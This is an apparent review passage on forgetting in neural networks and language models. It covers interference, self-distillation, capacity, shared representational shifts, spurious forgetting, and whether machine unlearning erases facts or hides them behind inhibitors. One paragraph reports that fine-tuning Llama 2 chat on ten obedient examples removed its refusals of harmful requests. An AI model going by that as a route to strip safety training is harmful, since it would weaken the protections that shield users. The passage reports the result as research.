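Studies of other facts also support interference. *Collaborative Parameter Learning* (2026) compared the weight changes that would improve a model's recall of new facts with those that would improve its recall of known ones. Forgetting was concentrated in the known facts whose weight changes were most strongly opposed to those for the new facts. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) found that learning new facts of one type caused errors mainly on facts of that type, but also some on other types.

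### Protecting outputs instead of weights

If a new fact does harm by changing the logits for old subjects, a method that keeps those logits stable should prevent forgetting. Kaplan and colleagues used self-distillation, in which a frozen copy of the model acts as a reference. They trained the model on known facts for one epoch, saved a copy, and then continued training on known and unknown facts with the loss

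$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda \sum_y p_y^{\text{old}} \log\frac{p_y^{\text{old}}}{p_y}$$

This formula leaves out a setting that smooths or sharpens the probabilities. The first term is the ordinary loss. The sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the model gives every token the same probability as the frozen copy and grows as their probabilities move apart. The multiplier $\lambda$ sets how heavily the divergence is weighted.

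The model ended with 91% of the held-out facts after self-distillation and 78% after ordinary fine-tuning, and it learned almost as many new facts (93% against 95%). Methods that restrict changes to the weights did much worse. Kaplan and colleagues tried penalties on the distance from earlier weights, and LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones. With these methods, the model kept at most 83% of the held-out facts when it learned the new ones equally well. With a stronger version of one penalty, it kept 87% but learned only 44% of the new facts.

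The associative memory suggests why. The size of the update $\Delta W_j$ depends on the new subject and the answers, but not on the key for Milan. A penalty on size therefore restrains a harmless update about an identifier as much as a harmful one about Bergadena. The KL penalty acts on the logits, where the harm appears, but it uses only the training questions. It can therefore protect the answer about Milan only if its effect spreads through the same overlaps as the harm.

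The penalty does not need to cover the whole vocabulary. When Kaplan and colleagues applied it only to the frozen copy's 76 most probable tokens, learning 10,000 city-like names caused about 3 points of forgetting. Applying it to 76 random tokens led to about 10 points, the same as using no penalty. Preventing forgetting therefore seems to depend on preserving the relative probabilities the model assigns to plausible answers. Under full self-distillation, the drift in the hidden representations also stopped at about 5%, as it had with identifiers.

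How much a model's outputs change is only a rough guide to how much it forgets. *RL's Razor* (2025) reports that forgetting follows the KL divergence between the fine-tuned and original models, measured on the new task, but does not establish whether interference or limited capacity explains this. In *Retaining by Doing* (2025), the correlation between that divergence and the loss on other tasks was only 0.52.

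### When capacity runs out

A million facts is a small load, so the identifier experiment does not rule out that capacity sometimes matters. With about 200 possible countries, each fact contains less than 8 bits of information, so a million contain less than 8 million bits. *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (2026) reports Allen-Zhu and Li's estimate that a trained model stores about 2 bits per weight. At that rate, Qwen 2.5 could store about 3 billion bits, and the new facts would take up less than 0.3% of that capacity.

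In *Forgetting in Language Models*, Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) brought models close to their limit. They pretrained a model with 6 million weights on English and Spanish text, once with 20 tokens per weight and once with 17,000. They then fine-tuned both versions on Spanish, with a KL penalty on text the model had generated before fine-tuning. Using such text to preserve old abilities is a form of replay, which mixes old training material with the new.

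The lightly trained model improved its Spanish without getting worse at English, but the heavily trained one could improve its Spanish only by getting worse at English. In related experiments with different amounts of pretraining, every model could reach a target level of Spanish under a weak penalty, but with severe forgetting. Under a strong penalty, small or heavily trained models forgot less but failed to reach the target. Among models pretrained to the same loss, larger ones forgot less.

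Replay made more difference than model size in most of these experiments. In a model with 205 million weights, it prevented most of the forgetting caused by fine-tuning on mathematics, and text generated by the model itself worked about as well as the real pretraining data. If replay prevents a loss while the model still learns the new material, the model evidently had room for both, so limited capacity explains only the forgetting that persists when training already rewards keeping old abilities. By this test, limited capacity caused little of the forgetting in Kaplan and colleagues' main experiment, because self-distillation prevented most of it and the model still learned the new facts almost as well.

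There are reasons to be cautious about the capacity result. Marek and colleagues tested mostly models with at most 46 million weights, and they inferred spare capacity from model size and pretraining loss without measuring what the models stored. Long pretraining may also make a model harder to change for reasons other than using up its capacity. *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* argues that some earlier estimates of capacity were too low because the models had not been trained enough, and finds that the number of facts a model can memorise grows exponentially with the size of its representations. A model that seems full may therefore still have capacity that the usual training cannot use.

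Capacity and overlap are also related. *Knowledge in Superposition* (2024) found that language models store facts in directions that are nearly at right angles, and that these directions are closer to right angles in larger models. A model with less capacity has to pack its facts more closely, so each new fact overlaps with more of them. The finding that larger models forget less therefore supports both accounts equally.

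### Forgetting in released models

Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, measured forgetting in almost 30 models that developers had trained further for practical use. They counted the questions each model answered correctly before this training and wrongly afterwards, and corrected for lucky guesses. Most models showed low to moderate forgetting. After instruction tuning, models forgot most on questions about culture and general knowledge, and larger models forgot less.

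These measurements show that ordinary training often does much less damage than training on a million city-like names, but they don't test the overlap account, because Harmon and colleagues did not measure how similar the new training data were to the forgotten facts. The losses from further pretraining on code or mathematics were spread across all categories. Some of the losses were failures to follow the question format. For example, one coding model might answer a question about a US president and then continue with code, which made its answer hard to extract.

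Kaplan and colleagues found a similarly modest effect when they fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 on 15,000 general instructions. Its accuracy on held-out facts rose from 82% to 87% and then fell to 80%, two points below where it started.

### Damaged or outcompeted

Kaplan and colleagues acknowledge that the interference they found may impair a model's recall of a fact without erasing it. Overlap cannot settle whether the fact was erased, as their associative memory example shows. Italy's lead for Milan shrank by 0.84, of which 0.63 came from a stronger rival, as in competition, and 0.21 from a weaker link to the right answer, as in overwriting. Both changes are proportional to the overlap, and the forgetting rule uses only the margin, which combines them, so it would predict the same forgetting if the whole change came from either one.

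The 11% drift in representations does not settle the question either, because it could involve either of two ways that Masip and colleagues say a changed representation can cause forgetting. A feature may fade or become entangled with others, which later layers cannot undo. Or it may remain distinct but point in a new direction, so that later layers no longer process it correctly. In that case, adjusting those layers would restore the lost ability.

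O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) report more direct evidence of competition in *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*. They taught a model with 4 billion weights 20 invented facts, one after another. When they taught each fact by repeating the same statement, the model answered only 1% of questions about earlier facts correctly by the end. They looked at 54 cases in which the model failed every question about a fact. Learning the fact had raised the log-probability of a sentence stating it, and a median of 69% of that rise remained. Of the 327 wrong answers in these cases, 69% contained material from a fact learned later, like the intrusions that Melton and Irwin counted in people. Together, these results suggest that newer facts often displaced older ones in the model's answers while much of the older learning survived.

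How the model learned the later facts mattered more than how it had learned the earlier one. When O'Neill and colleagues taught ten later facts with varied examples instead of repeated statements, accuracy on the earlier fact was about 38 points higher. The later facts were the same in both cases, so similarity between the subjects cannot explain the difference. The repeated statements had changed the weights more, which may be part of the reason.

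O'Neill and colleagues also tried to make successive weight updates overlap less. This lowered an overlap measure from 0.0076 to 0.0029, on a scale from 0 to 1, but did not clearly improve retention. This is weak evidence against Kaplan and colleagues' account, because the updates barely overlapped to begin with and the measure compares updates, not the representations of facts.

The surviving log-probability is also indirect evidence. O'Neill and colleagues measured it with only one sentence per fact and did not show that the model could be made to answer correctly again. The other 31% of the rise had disappeared, so later learning may have damaged the association as well as outcompeting it.

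## Forgetting as a shared loss of access

The interference that Kaplan and colleagues described affects facts individually, putting an old fact at risk if its representation overlaps with those of new facts. But fine-tuned models sometimes lose nearly all their answers on a task within a few hundred steps, and regain most of them after retraining on other questions. Thousands of separate sources of interference or inhibition seem unlikely to appear and vanish so quickly. A third explanation is that training moves the representations of many old memories in a common direction, so that the model loses access to them all at once and regains it if something reverses the move.

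### Relearning a few memories restores the rest

This idea is older than language models. Hinton and Plaut (1987), in *Using Fast Weights to Deblur Old Memories*, trained a small network on 100 random associations between strings of ten binary digits. After it had learned them perfectly, they taught it five new associations, which damaged the old ones, and then retrained it on half of the old ones. Early in the retraining, the 50 associations they left out improved almost as much as the 50 they included. The result was similar when they retrained the network on only 10 and left out 90.

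The associations were random, so the network could not have worked out one from another. Hinton and Plaut explain that each association is spread over many shared weights, and retraining on some of them pushes all the weights back towards their old values. A short calculation shows why this helps the rest. Suppose a network with a single linear output has learned the right output for two inputs, $a$ and $b$, and something then adds small random changes $g$ to its weights. The output for $a$ is now wrong by $g \cdot a$ and the output for $b$ by $g \cdot b$. A small step of retraining on $a$ alone, with learning rate $\eta$, changes the weights by $-\eta\,(g \cdot a)\,a$. Averaged over random changes with variance $\sigma^2$, the squared error on $b$ then changes by

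$$-2\eta\,\sigma^2\,(a \cdot b)^2$$

This is never positive, and it is zero only when the inputs are at right angles. If the inputs overlap, the damage tends to shift both outputs in a related way, so correcting one also corrects the other.

Long random vectors whose entries average zero are almost at right angles to each other, so with such inputs the benefit to any one association would shrink in larger networks. Hinton and Plaut used random vectors of zeros and ones, which overlap substantially at any length because their entries have a positive average. The recovery of unpractised memories is therefore strongest when all the inputs share a common component.

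Even unrelated learning can restore some of what a network has forgotten. In *Unicycling Helps Your French*, Harvey and Stone (1995) trained a similar network on 100 associations, damaged them by teaching it five others, and then taught it five more. In 63% of 380 runs, the network got better at the original associations during the first epoch of training on the last five. By the fifth epoch, the share had dropped below half. Harvey and Stone explain the effect by imagining a sphere centred on the original weights, with the damaged weights on its surface. In a space with many dimensions, a straight line from the surface to almost any unrelated point first passes through the inside of the sphere, so the weights initially move closer to their old values. Real training does not follow a straight line, and the effect was weaker than this argument predicts.

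Paul Atkins and Jaap Murre revisited the recovery of unrehearsed items in 1998. *Free-Lunch Learning* later proved that storing associations across shared weights necessarily leads to this recovery, and that it becomes more likely as the number of weights grows.

In these networks, a single change to the weights that damaged all the associations is enough to explain the results without an inhibitor. If people relearned ten words and regained ninety others, a psychologist might conclude that they had been suppressing the whole list, as Postman did when he proposed response-set suppression. The context-change account of human forgetting is closer to the explanation for the networks, because restoring the right context makes many memories accessible at once.

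### Spurious forgetting in language models

In 2024 Suhas Kotha, Jacob Springer and Aditi Raghunathan reported that changing the prompt could restore abilities that language models seemed to have lost in fine-tuning. Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) named this kind of loss in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*. They fine-tuned a chat version of Llama 2, which had resisted every harmful request in a standard test, on ten examples meant to make it absolutely obedient. It then resisted none. Training it on ten refusals raised the share it resisted to about 99%. Those ten refusals cannot have contained everything the original safety training taught, but they might have taught the model a new and cruder habit of refusing, so the result does not prove that the original training had survived.

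A more controlled experiment avoids this problem. Zheng and colleagues pretrained a model on statements about 100,000 invented people, giving each person's birthday, employer and four other attributes. They trained it to answer questions about these people, and then to answer questions about 20,000 new people. Within 150 steps of this last stage, its accuracy on the original people fell from nearly 100% to about 10%. At many points during training, they copied the model, retrained the copy for one epoch on half of the original questions, and tested it on the other half. Copies from the first 150 steps answered nearly all the test questions correctly, and a copy from the end of training answered 96% correctly. The retraining did not include the answers to the test questions, so those answers must have remained in the model's weights.

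Zheng and colleagues concluded that the model had kept nearly all of its knowledge but lost its "task alignment", the ability to apply that knowledge to a task. The first 150 steps changed the weights in nearly the same directions as the original question training had, which suggests that those steps undid that training. Freezing the lower layers during the last stage left accuracy on the old questions at 44%, compared with 11% after ordinary fine-tuning and at most 22% with the other methods they tried. Task alignment describes what the model lost, but it does not explain how so few steps could make so many answers inaccessible.

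Zhang, Cao and colleagues, in *Pattern Shifting or Knowledge Losing?*, found signs that such hidden knowledge eventually disappears. They trained Llama 2 on instructions for up to ten epochs, then retrained copies from different epochs on plain web text similar to its pretraining data. This restored scores on two knowledge tests to their original level or above for copies from the early epochs. Scores for copies from the late epochs improved but stayed below the original level. All the differences were within a few percentage points.

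### Forgetting that reverses itself

Palit and colleagues found a case in which old facts return without a new prompt or retraining on old material. They used invented biographies of four groups of people and randomly split the possible values of each attribute, such as the list of employers, in half. Their letter labels for the groups are unrelated to the A-B, A-C design.

| Group | When the network learned it | Where its answers came from |
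|---|---|---|
| A | Pretraining | First half |
| B | Pretraining | Second half |
| B′ | Fine-tuning | Second half |
| C | Fine-tuning, in a separate run | Both halves |

They pretrained a small transformer, the type of network used for language models, on A and B together, with 2,000 people in each. They then fine-tuned it only on 500 new people. When the new people were group C, the network forgot A and B slowly and steadily. When the new people were group B′, recall of B barely changed at first, but recall of A collapsed, recovered and then slowly declined. In a network with the usual feed-forward weights, recall of A fell to 53% by step 30, rose to 93% although A never reappeared in training, and then declined to 75%. In a simpler network without feed-forward weights, it fell as low as 12%.

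Even at that low point, the right answer still scored highest within its own half of the vocabulary for 86% of the A facts. This is the test of removing a rival, except that it excludes half of the possible answers instead of one. The network was giving answers from the wrong half rather than mixing up the people in A with each other.

To find out why, Palit and colleagues built an associative memory in which each fact links a key to an answer. The key of fact $i$ is

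$$k_i = \sqrt{\alpha}\,\mu + \sqrt{1-\alpha}\,e_i$$

where $\mu$ is a direction that all keys share, $e_i$ is a random direction specific to the fact, and $\alpha$ sets how much the keys have in common. In the biographies, the shared part comes from wording such as "The hometown of", which is the same for everyone. The memory multiplies the key by a weight matrix $W$ to get a hidden representation, $h_i = W k_i$. It then rescales this representation to a fixed length, a step called normalization that all transformers include, and multiplies the result by the output weights to get the logits.

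This memory reproduced the collapse, the recovery and the erosion only when the keys shared structure, the new answers all came from one half of the vocabulary, and the network normalized its representations. The A facts faded only gradually when the keys shared little structure or the new answers came from both halves. Without normalization, the A facts collapsed and never recovered.

### How the common shift grows

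When the memory trains on $n$ new facts, each of them changes $W$ along its own key. Let $\delta_b$ be the slope of new fact $b$'s loss with respect to its hidden representation. One training step with learning rate $\eta$ then moves the hidden representation of an old fact $a$ by

$$\Delta h_a = -\frac{\eta}{n}\sum_b (k_b \cdot k_a)\,\delta_b \;\approx\; -\eta\,\alpha\,\bar{\delta}$$

where $\bar{\delta}$ is the average slope over the new facts. The approximation holds because random directions in a large space are nearly at right angles, so any two keys overlap by about $\alpha$, and the small deviations mostly cancel. The right-hand side is the same for every old fact, so they all move together.

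The shift hides the A facts only if the slopes of the new facts share a push towards some answers over others. At the start of fine-tuning, the model's guesses about the people in B′ are spread over both halves of the vocabulary, while all the correct answers are in one. Every slope therefore includes a push towards that half, which remains when the slopes are averaged. The pushes towards particular answers differ from fact to fact and largely cancel. When the new answers came from both halves, the old representations still moved together almost as far, but the push towards either half was ten times weaker.

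The common push also acts much faster than the model learns individual facts. A new fact's own slope affects its representation with a weight of $1/n$, while the part that all slopes share has a weight of $\alpha$. In the simulations, $n$ was 128 and $\alpha$ was 0.5, so the shared part had 64 times the weight. The model learned which half to answer from long before it learned the individual answers, and the A facts collapsed in the meantime.

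### How normalization withdraws it

Let $s$ be the length of the common shift and $\sigma$ the size of the individual part of a representation, which sets one fact apart from the others. Normalization fixes the total length, so the individual part makes up a fraction $\sigma/\sqrt{s^2+\sigma^2}$ of it. If $\sigma$ is 1, a shift of 2 reduces this fraction to 0.45, while a shift of 0.5 leaves it at 0.89. Palit and colleagues derive the speed at which the shift grows in a space of $d$ dimensions, assuming for simplicity that $s$ and $\sigma$ are the same for all new facts:

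$$\frac{ds}{dt} = \alpha\sqrt{d}\;\frac{\sigma\,(\sigma\,\gamma_{\text{sh}} - s\,\gamma_{\text{ind}})}{(s^2+\sigma^2)^{3/2}}$$

Here $\gamma_{\text{sh}}$ measures how much the shared direction favours the right answers for the new facts over the model's current predictions, and $\gamma_{\text{ind}}$ measures the same for the individual parts. The other quantities are all positive, so the shift grows when the bracketed expression is positive and shrinks when it is negative.

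At the start $\gamma_{\text{sh}}$ is positive, because the shared direction leads to the correct half. The individual parts of the new facts still point to wrong answers, so the loss falls if these parts count for less, and $\gamma_{\text{ind}}$ is negative. Both terms therefore make the shift grow. Once the guesses are in the correct half, the shared direction cannot help to choose among the answers there, and $\gamma_{\text{sh}}$ drops to nearly zero. When the model has learned the individual answers, $\gamma_{\text{ind}}$ turns positive. A large shift now weakens the part of each representation that holds the right answer, so training reduces the shift. The old facts share this shift, so reducing it also makes them accessible again as a side effect.

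Without normalization the speed is simply $\alpha\gamma_{\text{sh}}$. The shift stops growing when the shared direction is no longer useful, but nothing pulls it back.

Palit and colleagues also tested the explanation in the transformer by changing the learning rate and the number of examples per step. The low point came anywhere from step 34 to step 100, but the network always knew between 36% and 44% of the new facts by then. The end of the collapse therefore tracked how many new facts the network had learned rather than how much it had trained, as the equation predicts. When there were fewer new facts, the network had learned a larger share of them by the low point, and the associative memory reproduced this too. The equation does not explain why higher learning rates made the collapse deeper.

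The recovery remains incomplete for two reasons. Training shrinks the shift less and less as the errors on the new facts disappear, so some of the shift remains. Small overlaps between individual keys also keep changing each old fact in a different way. When the associative memory got an A fact wrong, it gave the answer to the new fact with the most similar key twice as often as the answer to a random new fact. This slow loss is interference between particular facts, as in Kaplan and colleagues' overlap experiments.

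Replaying some old facts reduces the shared loss of access more than it reduces the erosion of individual facts. When Palit and colleagues mixed 16 of 128 old facts into the new training, recall of the others fell to 50% at its lowest, compared with 17% without replay. The replayed facts had counteracted the shift they shared with the rest, much as in Hinton and Plaut's network. Final recall of the others improved less, from 54% without replay to 62% with it, because replaying one fact does little to stop the erosion of another.

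### Removing the shift

If a common shift causes the collapse, subtracting it should restore recall of the old facts. In the transformer, Palit and colleagues measured how each A fact's logits had changed since the start of fine-tuning. They then subtracted the average change over all A facts about the same attribute, leaving only the change specific to each fact. This eliminated the collapse. In the network with feed-forward weights, recall at the low point rose from 53% to 99%, and only the slow decline remained.

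Keeping only the average change also produced a collapse and a recovery, but the collapse was shallower. The average change brought the old answers close to losing to other answers, and changes specific to each fact then made many of them lose. Those specific changes did not cause a collapse on their own.

The hardest test used OLMo 2 1B, an open language model with about a billion weights, trained on ordinary text. Palit and colleagues tracked 422 facts, 87% of which the model recalled before fine-tuning. In one run they taught it about invented people with randomly assigned employers, cities, countries and languages. In another they taught it which companies make certain real products. No new answer began with the same token as an answer to an old fact.

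The change in a weight matrix is a sum of rank-one pieces, which can be ordered from largest to smallest. While the common shift dominates the update, it should be concentrated in the largest piece. Palit and colleagues removed the largest piece from the update of each of the 112 matrices in the model's layers. As a control, they removed a random rank-one piece of the same size.

| New facts | Step | Old facts, as trained | Old facts, largest piece removed | Old facts, random piece removed | New facts, as trained | New facts, largest piece removed |
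|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented people | 80 | 28% | 77% | 28% | 3% | 1% |
| Invented people | 400 | 38% | 70% | 38% | 90% | 40% |
| Real products | 80 | 73% | 88% | 73% | 46% | 25% |
| Real products | 400 | 55% | 79% | 55% | 100% | 66% |

Removing the largest piece restored most of the lost facts, and removing a random one changed nothing. The edit also made the model worse at the new facts, so it might only have undone some of the training. To check, Palit and colleagues compared the edited and unedited models at points where both recalled the same share of the new facts. With the real products, when both recalled 34% of the new facts, the edited model recalled 88% of the old ones and the unedited model recalled 73%. When both recalled 66% of the new facts, the gap was smaller, 79% against 72%. The edit therefore did more than undo training. Removing the second-largest piece would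 have been a harder test than removing a random one, because nothing in training favored a random direction.

Recall of the old facts recovered without any edit only in the run with invented people. A person's employer or city cannot be guessed from an invented name, so the shared direction could lead the model to the right set of answers but could not help it choose among them. Training then undid the shift. A product's maker can be partly guessed from the type of product, since a car model is likely to come from a carmaker. The shared direction therefore stayed useful, training never undid the shift, and recall of the old facts kept falling even after the model had learned all the new ones. If this explanation is right, the common structure that helps a model generalise to new facts also keeps it from recalling the old ones. Palit and colleagues note that the two sets of facts also differed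 in other ways and that they tested only one pretrained model.

A common shift can also improve recall. In the first 25 to 30 steps, before the collapse, recall of the old facts rose from 87% to about 93%. For every newly recalled fact, the model had already scored the right answer above the other possible answers, but had continued the sentence with something that was not an answer. Fine-tuning on documents full of facts raised the scores of answers in general.

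### Fast suppression and slow drift

Luo and colleagues also observed a fast loss followed by a slow one in their experiments with an artificial grammar, but their fine-tuning only narrowed what the model had learned, without adding new facts. The grammar replaces a starting symbol with a pair of symbols, then replaces each of those with another pair, and so on through four levels, producing 16 tokens. In the main version, pretraining used six interchangeable rules for each symbol, and fine-tuning kept three.

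Luo and colleagues had the model generate thousands of sequences, worked out which rules it had used, and counted the deleted ones. To measure how the model represented what it read, they replaced one kept rule in a sequence with a deleted rule for the same symbol and compared the model's hidden representations before and after. A similarity near 1 means that the model treats the two rules as equivalent. They also tested whether the model could predict a token that followed from a kept rule when the text before it was full of deleted ones.

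The model stopped using the deleted rules in its writing long before its representations changed, starting with those at the lowest level. Its predictions from text that used many of the deleted rules stayed accurate until about the time the representations changed, then got worse.

Luo and colleagues used the learning rate to show that the two losses have different causes. Their training algorithm, Adam, makes each update to a weight about as large as the learning rate $\eta$, however steep the slope is. If successive updates point the same way, a weight moves a distance of about $\eta t$ in $t$ steps. If their directions are random, it moves only about $\eta\sqrt{t}$. The number of steps needed to move a distance $D$ is therefore

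$$t_{\text{steady}} \approx \frac{D}{\eta}, \qquad t_{\text{random}} \approx \left(\frac{D}{\eta}\right)^2$$

Cutting the learning rate to a tenth would make a steady change take ten times as many steps and a random drift a hundred times as many. Across three learning rates, the number of steps before the deleted rules disappeared from the output scaled as expected for a steady change, while the number before the representations were lost scaled as expected for random drift.

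They also changed the training objective so that it stopped pushing down any token whose logit was already more than 8 below the highest. The model then kept producing deleted rules at a low rate, but its representations decayed on the same schedule as before. Continued pressure against the deleted rules therefore did not cause the late loss. A strong enough pull towards the pretrained weights prevented the late loss and barely affected the early one.

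Their test with French and English used a model with 34 million weights, pretrained on documents that switched randomly between the two languages from sentence to sentence. During fine-tuning on English, French disappeared from the output well before step 100. To see whether the model still understood French, Luo and colleagues compared its representations of real French sentences with its representations of scrambled versions. The two became more alike only after step 100. When they retrained the model on both languages from step 100, French recovered quickly. From step 1,000 onwards, recovery took much longer, almost as long as learning French took for a model trained only on English. They found similar results when they fine-tuned on French instead, and with English and Turkish.

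There is less evidence from larger models. Luo and colleagues trained two coding models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights, to use only one style of indentation or text formatting, and found a similar separation "in limited cases". They studied only training that narrows the data and did not test reinforcement learning. They also acknowledge that their explanation of why some rules disappear sooner than others is justified only for the lowest level of the grammar.

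### Deleted rules and unpractised words

Luo and colleagues' work resembles experiments on retrieval-induced forgetting, though they do not make the comparison themselves. A grammar symbol is like a category such as "fruit", and its interchangeable rules are like the members of that category. Pretraining corresponds to studying all the members, and fine-tuning on half the rules corresponds to practising half the members. Afterwards the model rarely produces the other rules, just as people who have practised "orange" have trouble recalling "lemon".

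A psychologist would next test the missing items another way, such as by asking people to recognise them. Putting deleted rules in the text is a similar test, because it supplies the rule and measures only whether the model can still use it. The model can still do so for a long time. If fine-tuning had weakened the memory of the rule, as Anderson's theory would predict, this test should have shown it early. By the psychologists' logic, the early forgetting looks more like competition than inhibition of the memory.

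The comparison is incomplete because every symbol lost half its rules, so nothing corresponds to the unpractised categories used as a baseline in human experiments. Reading a rule and producing it may also rely on different weights, and the links used for production do seem to have changed. When Luo and colleagues retrained the model on the full grammar after the fast stage, it relearned the rules at the upper three levels much faster than a new network learned them, which is a clear case of savings. But relearning took longer after more fine-tuning, even while the representations were intact, and rules at the lowest level always took longer to relearn than to learn from scratch. These relearning results come from a single run.

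This pattern suggests that the old outputs had become weaker and also had stronger competitors. Cross-entropy pushes down outputs other than the target, so it would weaken the old ones without any inhibitor. If so, the early forgetting comes from both competition and weakened output links, both due to interference, while the representations the model uses for reading remain intact.

### Shared loss and interference

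The common shift is also a form of interference, because other learning causes it. The formula for $\Delta h_a$ multiplies an overlap by an error, as in Kaplan and colleagues' associative memory. Whether forgetting is shared or specific depends on how the contributions of the new facts add up. The total for 500 new facts is 500 times a single contribution if they all point in the same direction, but only about 22 times (the square root of 500) if their directions are random.

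The collapse in group A is a case of competition at the output, since the right answers return when the other half of the vocabulary is excluded. But it differs from the competition McGeoch described, in which a person learns a second response to the same cue. Here the rival answers gained strength for every question at once, even though nobody taught the network a new answer about anyone in group A.

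In the independent-cue test, forgetting that persists with a new cue is one of Anderson's signs of inhibition. But a common shift produces the same result in a network without any inhibitor, as long as the new cue shares enough with the old ones. Palit and colleagues tested recall with phrasings they had not used in training, and recall of the A facts still collapsed. If a prompt differs enough to escape the shift, the answer may come back, which could be why changing the prompt worked for Kotha and colleagues.

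Postman's response-set suppression resembles the common shift even more closely, since it affects a whole set of responses and fades even if people don't study those responses again. However, people recovered their first-list responses after they had stopped learning, whereas the shift shrinks only while training on the new facts continues, so the old facts stay inaccessible if training stops during the collapse.

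The slow erosion points back to overwriting as an explanation. Palit and colleagues entirely prevented the collapse in the associative memory by removing the shared part of the update at every training step. But after 5,000 steps, the memory recalled only 45% of the old facts, no better than the 51% it recalled without this protection. For group B, whose answers came from the same half as the new ones, removing the shift made almost no difference at any stage. A shared loss of access can therefore explain sudden forgetting that is easy to reverse, but not the damage that builds up over long training or the forgetting of facts that the shift never hid.

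It is unclear how much of the forgetting in models that people use is reversible. In *HyperRepair*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) left the weights of fine-tuned models unchanged and added a correction to the final hidden representation. They predicted the correction from the average change in the model's representations on 150 general prompts. Six repaired models reached 93.4% of their base models' average score on 15 general tests. This fits the idea that a common shift had hidden intact abilities. But Tang and colleagues had trained the repair method on general questions with their answers, so the correction may have supplied some of the missing ability.

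In *Spectral Unforgetting*, Abro and Tahir (2026) found nearly the opposite of the OLMo experiment. In 14 fine-tuned models, they kept the largest pieces of each weight update and removed the many small ones, which resemble random noise. On tests where fine-tuning had lowered the score by at least three points, this recovered 81% of the loss on average, and the models kept 97% of their accuracy on the new task. The damage in these models seems to lie in scattered small changes, which fits Luo and colleagues' account of slow drift. Mixing the old and new weights recovered 76%, but kept less of what the models had gained on other tests. Much of the recovery may therefore come from shrinking the update, regardless of which pieces are removed.

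## The case for inhibition in machine unlearning

In ordinary fine-tuning, a model loses old facts as a by-product of learning something else. Machine unlearning aims to cause this loss, and many methods penalise the model for giving the old answer. If training ever creates an inhibitor, a mechanism in the network that suppresses one answer without supporting another, unlearning is the most likely place to find it.

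### Objectives that penalise an answer

Researchers call the data to be forgotten the forget set and the data to be kept the retain set. Write $p$ for the probability that the model gives an unwanted answer from the forget set, and $p_0$ for that probability before unlearning. Four objectives are especially common:

- *Gradient ascent* minimises $\log p$, which is the ordinary loss with its sign reversed.
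- *Gradient difference* minimises $\log p + L_r$, where $L_r$ is the ordinary loss on the retain set.
- *Negative preference optimization* (NPO) minimises $\frac{2}{\beta}\log\left(1 + (p/p_0)^{\beta}\right)$, usually with a retain term as well. The setting $\beta$ controls how soon the penalty eases off.
- *Representation misdirection* (RMU) minimises $\lVert h - c\,u\rVert^2$, where $h$ is a middle layer's representation of text from the forget set, $u$ is a fixed random direction and $c$ is a chosen length. A second term keeps the representations of other text where they were.

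The first three all push $\log p$ down, but NPO multiplies the push by

$$W = \frac{2\,(p/p_0)^{\beta}}{1 + (p/p_0)^{\beta}}$$

This weight starts at 1. With $\beta = 0.5$, it falls to 0.18 by the time the answer has become a hundred times less likely. Gradient ascent has no such weight to limit its updates. RMU scrambles the representation from which the model would have computed the answer, and its loss has no term for the answer itself.

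A network can satisfy a penalty on $p$ in more than one way. An answer's logit depends on contributions from many neurons, meaning the individual numbers that the layers compute. Suppose two neurons contribute 3 and 2 to the logit of an unwanted answer, and training must reduce the total from 5 to 1. Training could shrink the contributions to 0.6 and 0.4, which would damage the stored association. It could also leave them unchanged and use a third neuron as an inhibitor that contributes −4 whenever the question comes up. The penalty depends only on the total, so it is the same for both solutions. A retain term may even favour the inhibitor, because the two original neurons probably help with other answers that would suffer if their contributions shrank.

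Ordinary fine-tuning puts much less pressure on a network to develop an inhibitor than unlearning does. Its training signal against an old answer weakens as the new answer becomes more likely, and old facts that never come up in training get no signal specifically against them.

Erasing and inhibiting a fact are the same operation in a one-layer associative memory like the one Kaplan and colleagues analysed, because subtracting the fact's own product from the matrix does both. An inhibitor can be separate from the fact it suppresses only if the network has several routes to an answer, as language models do.

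### Neurons that count against the answer

Yang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Erase or Hide?*, looked for such inhibitors. They made two models with 3 billion weights each, Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5, unlearn facts about celebrities, such as which country a politician comes from. They gave every neuron an attribution score for each unwanted answer:

$$A = h \times \frac{\partial p}{\partial h}$$

Here $h$ is the neuron's value, and the derivative is the rate at which $p$ changes with $h$. The product estimates how much the neuron currently adds to or subtracts from $p$.

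Yang and colleagues then compared the neurons' scores before and after unlearning, adding up the largest losses of positive influence and the largest gains in negative influence. For most methods, the gains in negative influence were larger, whereas erasing a fact should mainly remove positive influence. They concluded that unlearning had mostly preserved the neurons that hold the facts and had created "spurious unlearning neurons" that hide those facts. The spurious neurons appeared mainly in the parts of the attention layers that determine which tokens exchange information.

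This is the most direct evidence for inhibition in unlearned models, but the attribution score cannot distinguish a neuron that inhibits the right answer from one that promotes a rival. Probabilities sum to one, so a neuron that only raises a rival's logit also lowers the right answer's probability, $p$, and gets a negative score. The score also depends on $p$ itself. With two possible answers, a neuron that contributes $c$ to the right answer's logit lead has a score of $c\,p(1-p)$, and $p(1-p)$ is largest when $p$ is 0.5.

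Suppose one neuron contributes 5 to the lead and another contributes −2, so $p$ is 0.95. Training then adds a neuron that raises the rival's logit by 3 and lowers $p$ to 0.5.

| Neuron | Contribution to the lead | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supports the answer | 5 | 0.23 | 1.25 |
| Already opposed it | −2 | −0.09 | −0.50 |
| New, supports the rival | −3 | none | −0.75 |

The two old neurons have not changed, and the only new one supports a rival. But negative influence has grown by 1.16 and no positive influence has been lost, so by Yang and colleagues' measure the fact is hidden behind new inhibition. Yang and colleagues observed positive and negative scores growing together under gradient difference, as they do here, but their measure ignores positive growth. If unlearning instead drove $p$ close to zero, all the scores would shrink, and the measure would overstate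 how much positive influence had been lost.

Yang and colleagues also identified these neurons by attribution and did not try ablation, which means switching neurons off to see what happens. If the neurons were suppressing intact facts, switching them off should bring the answers back for the right questions.

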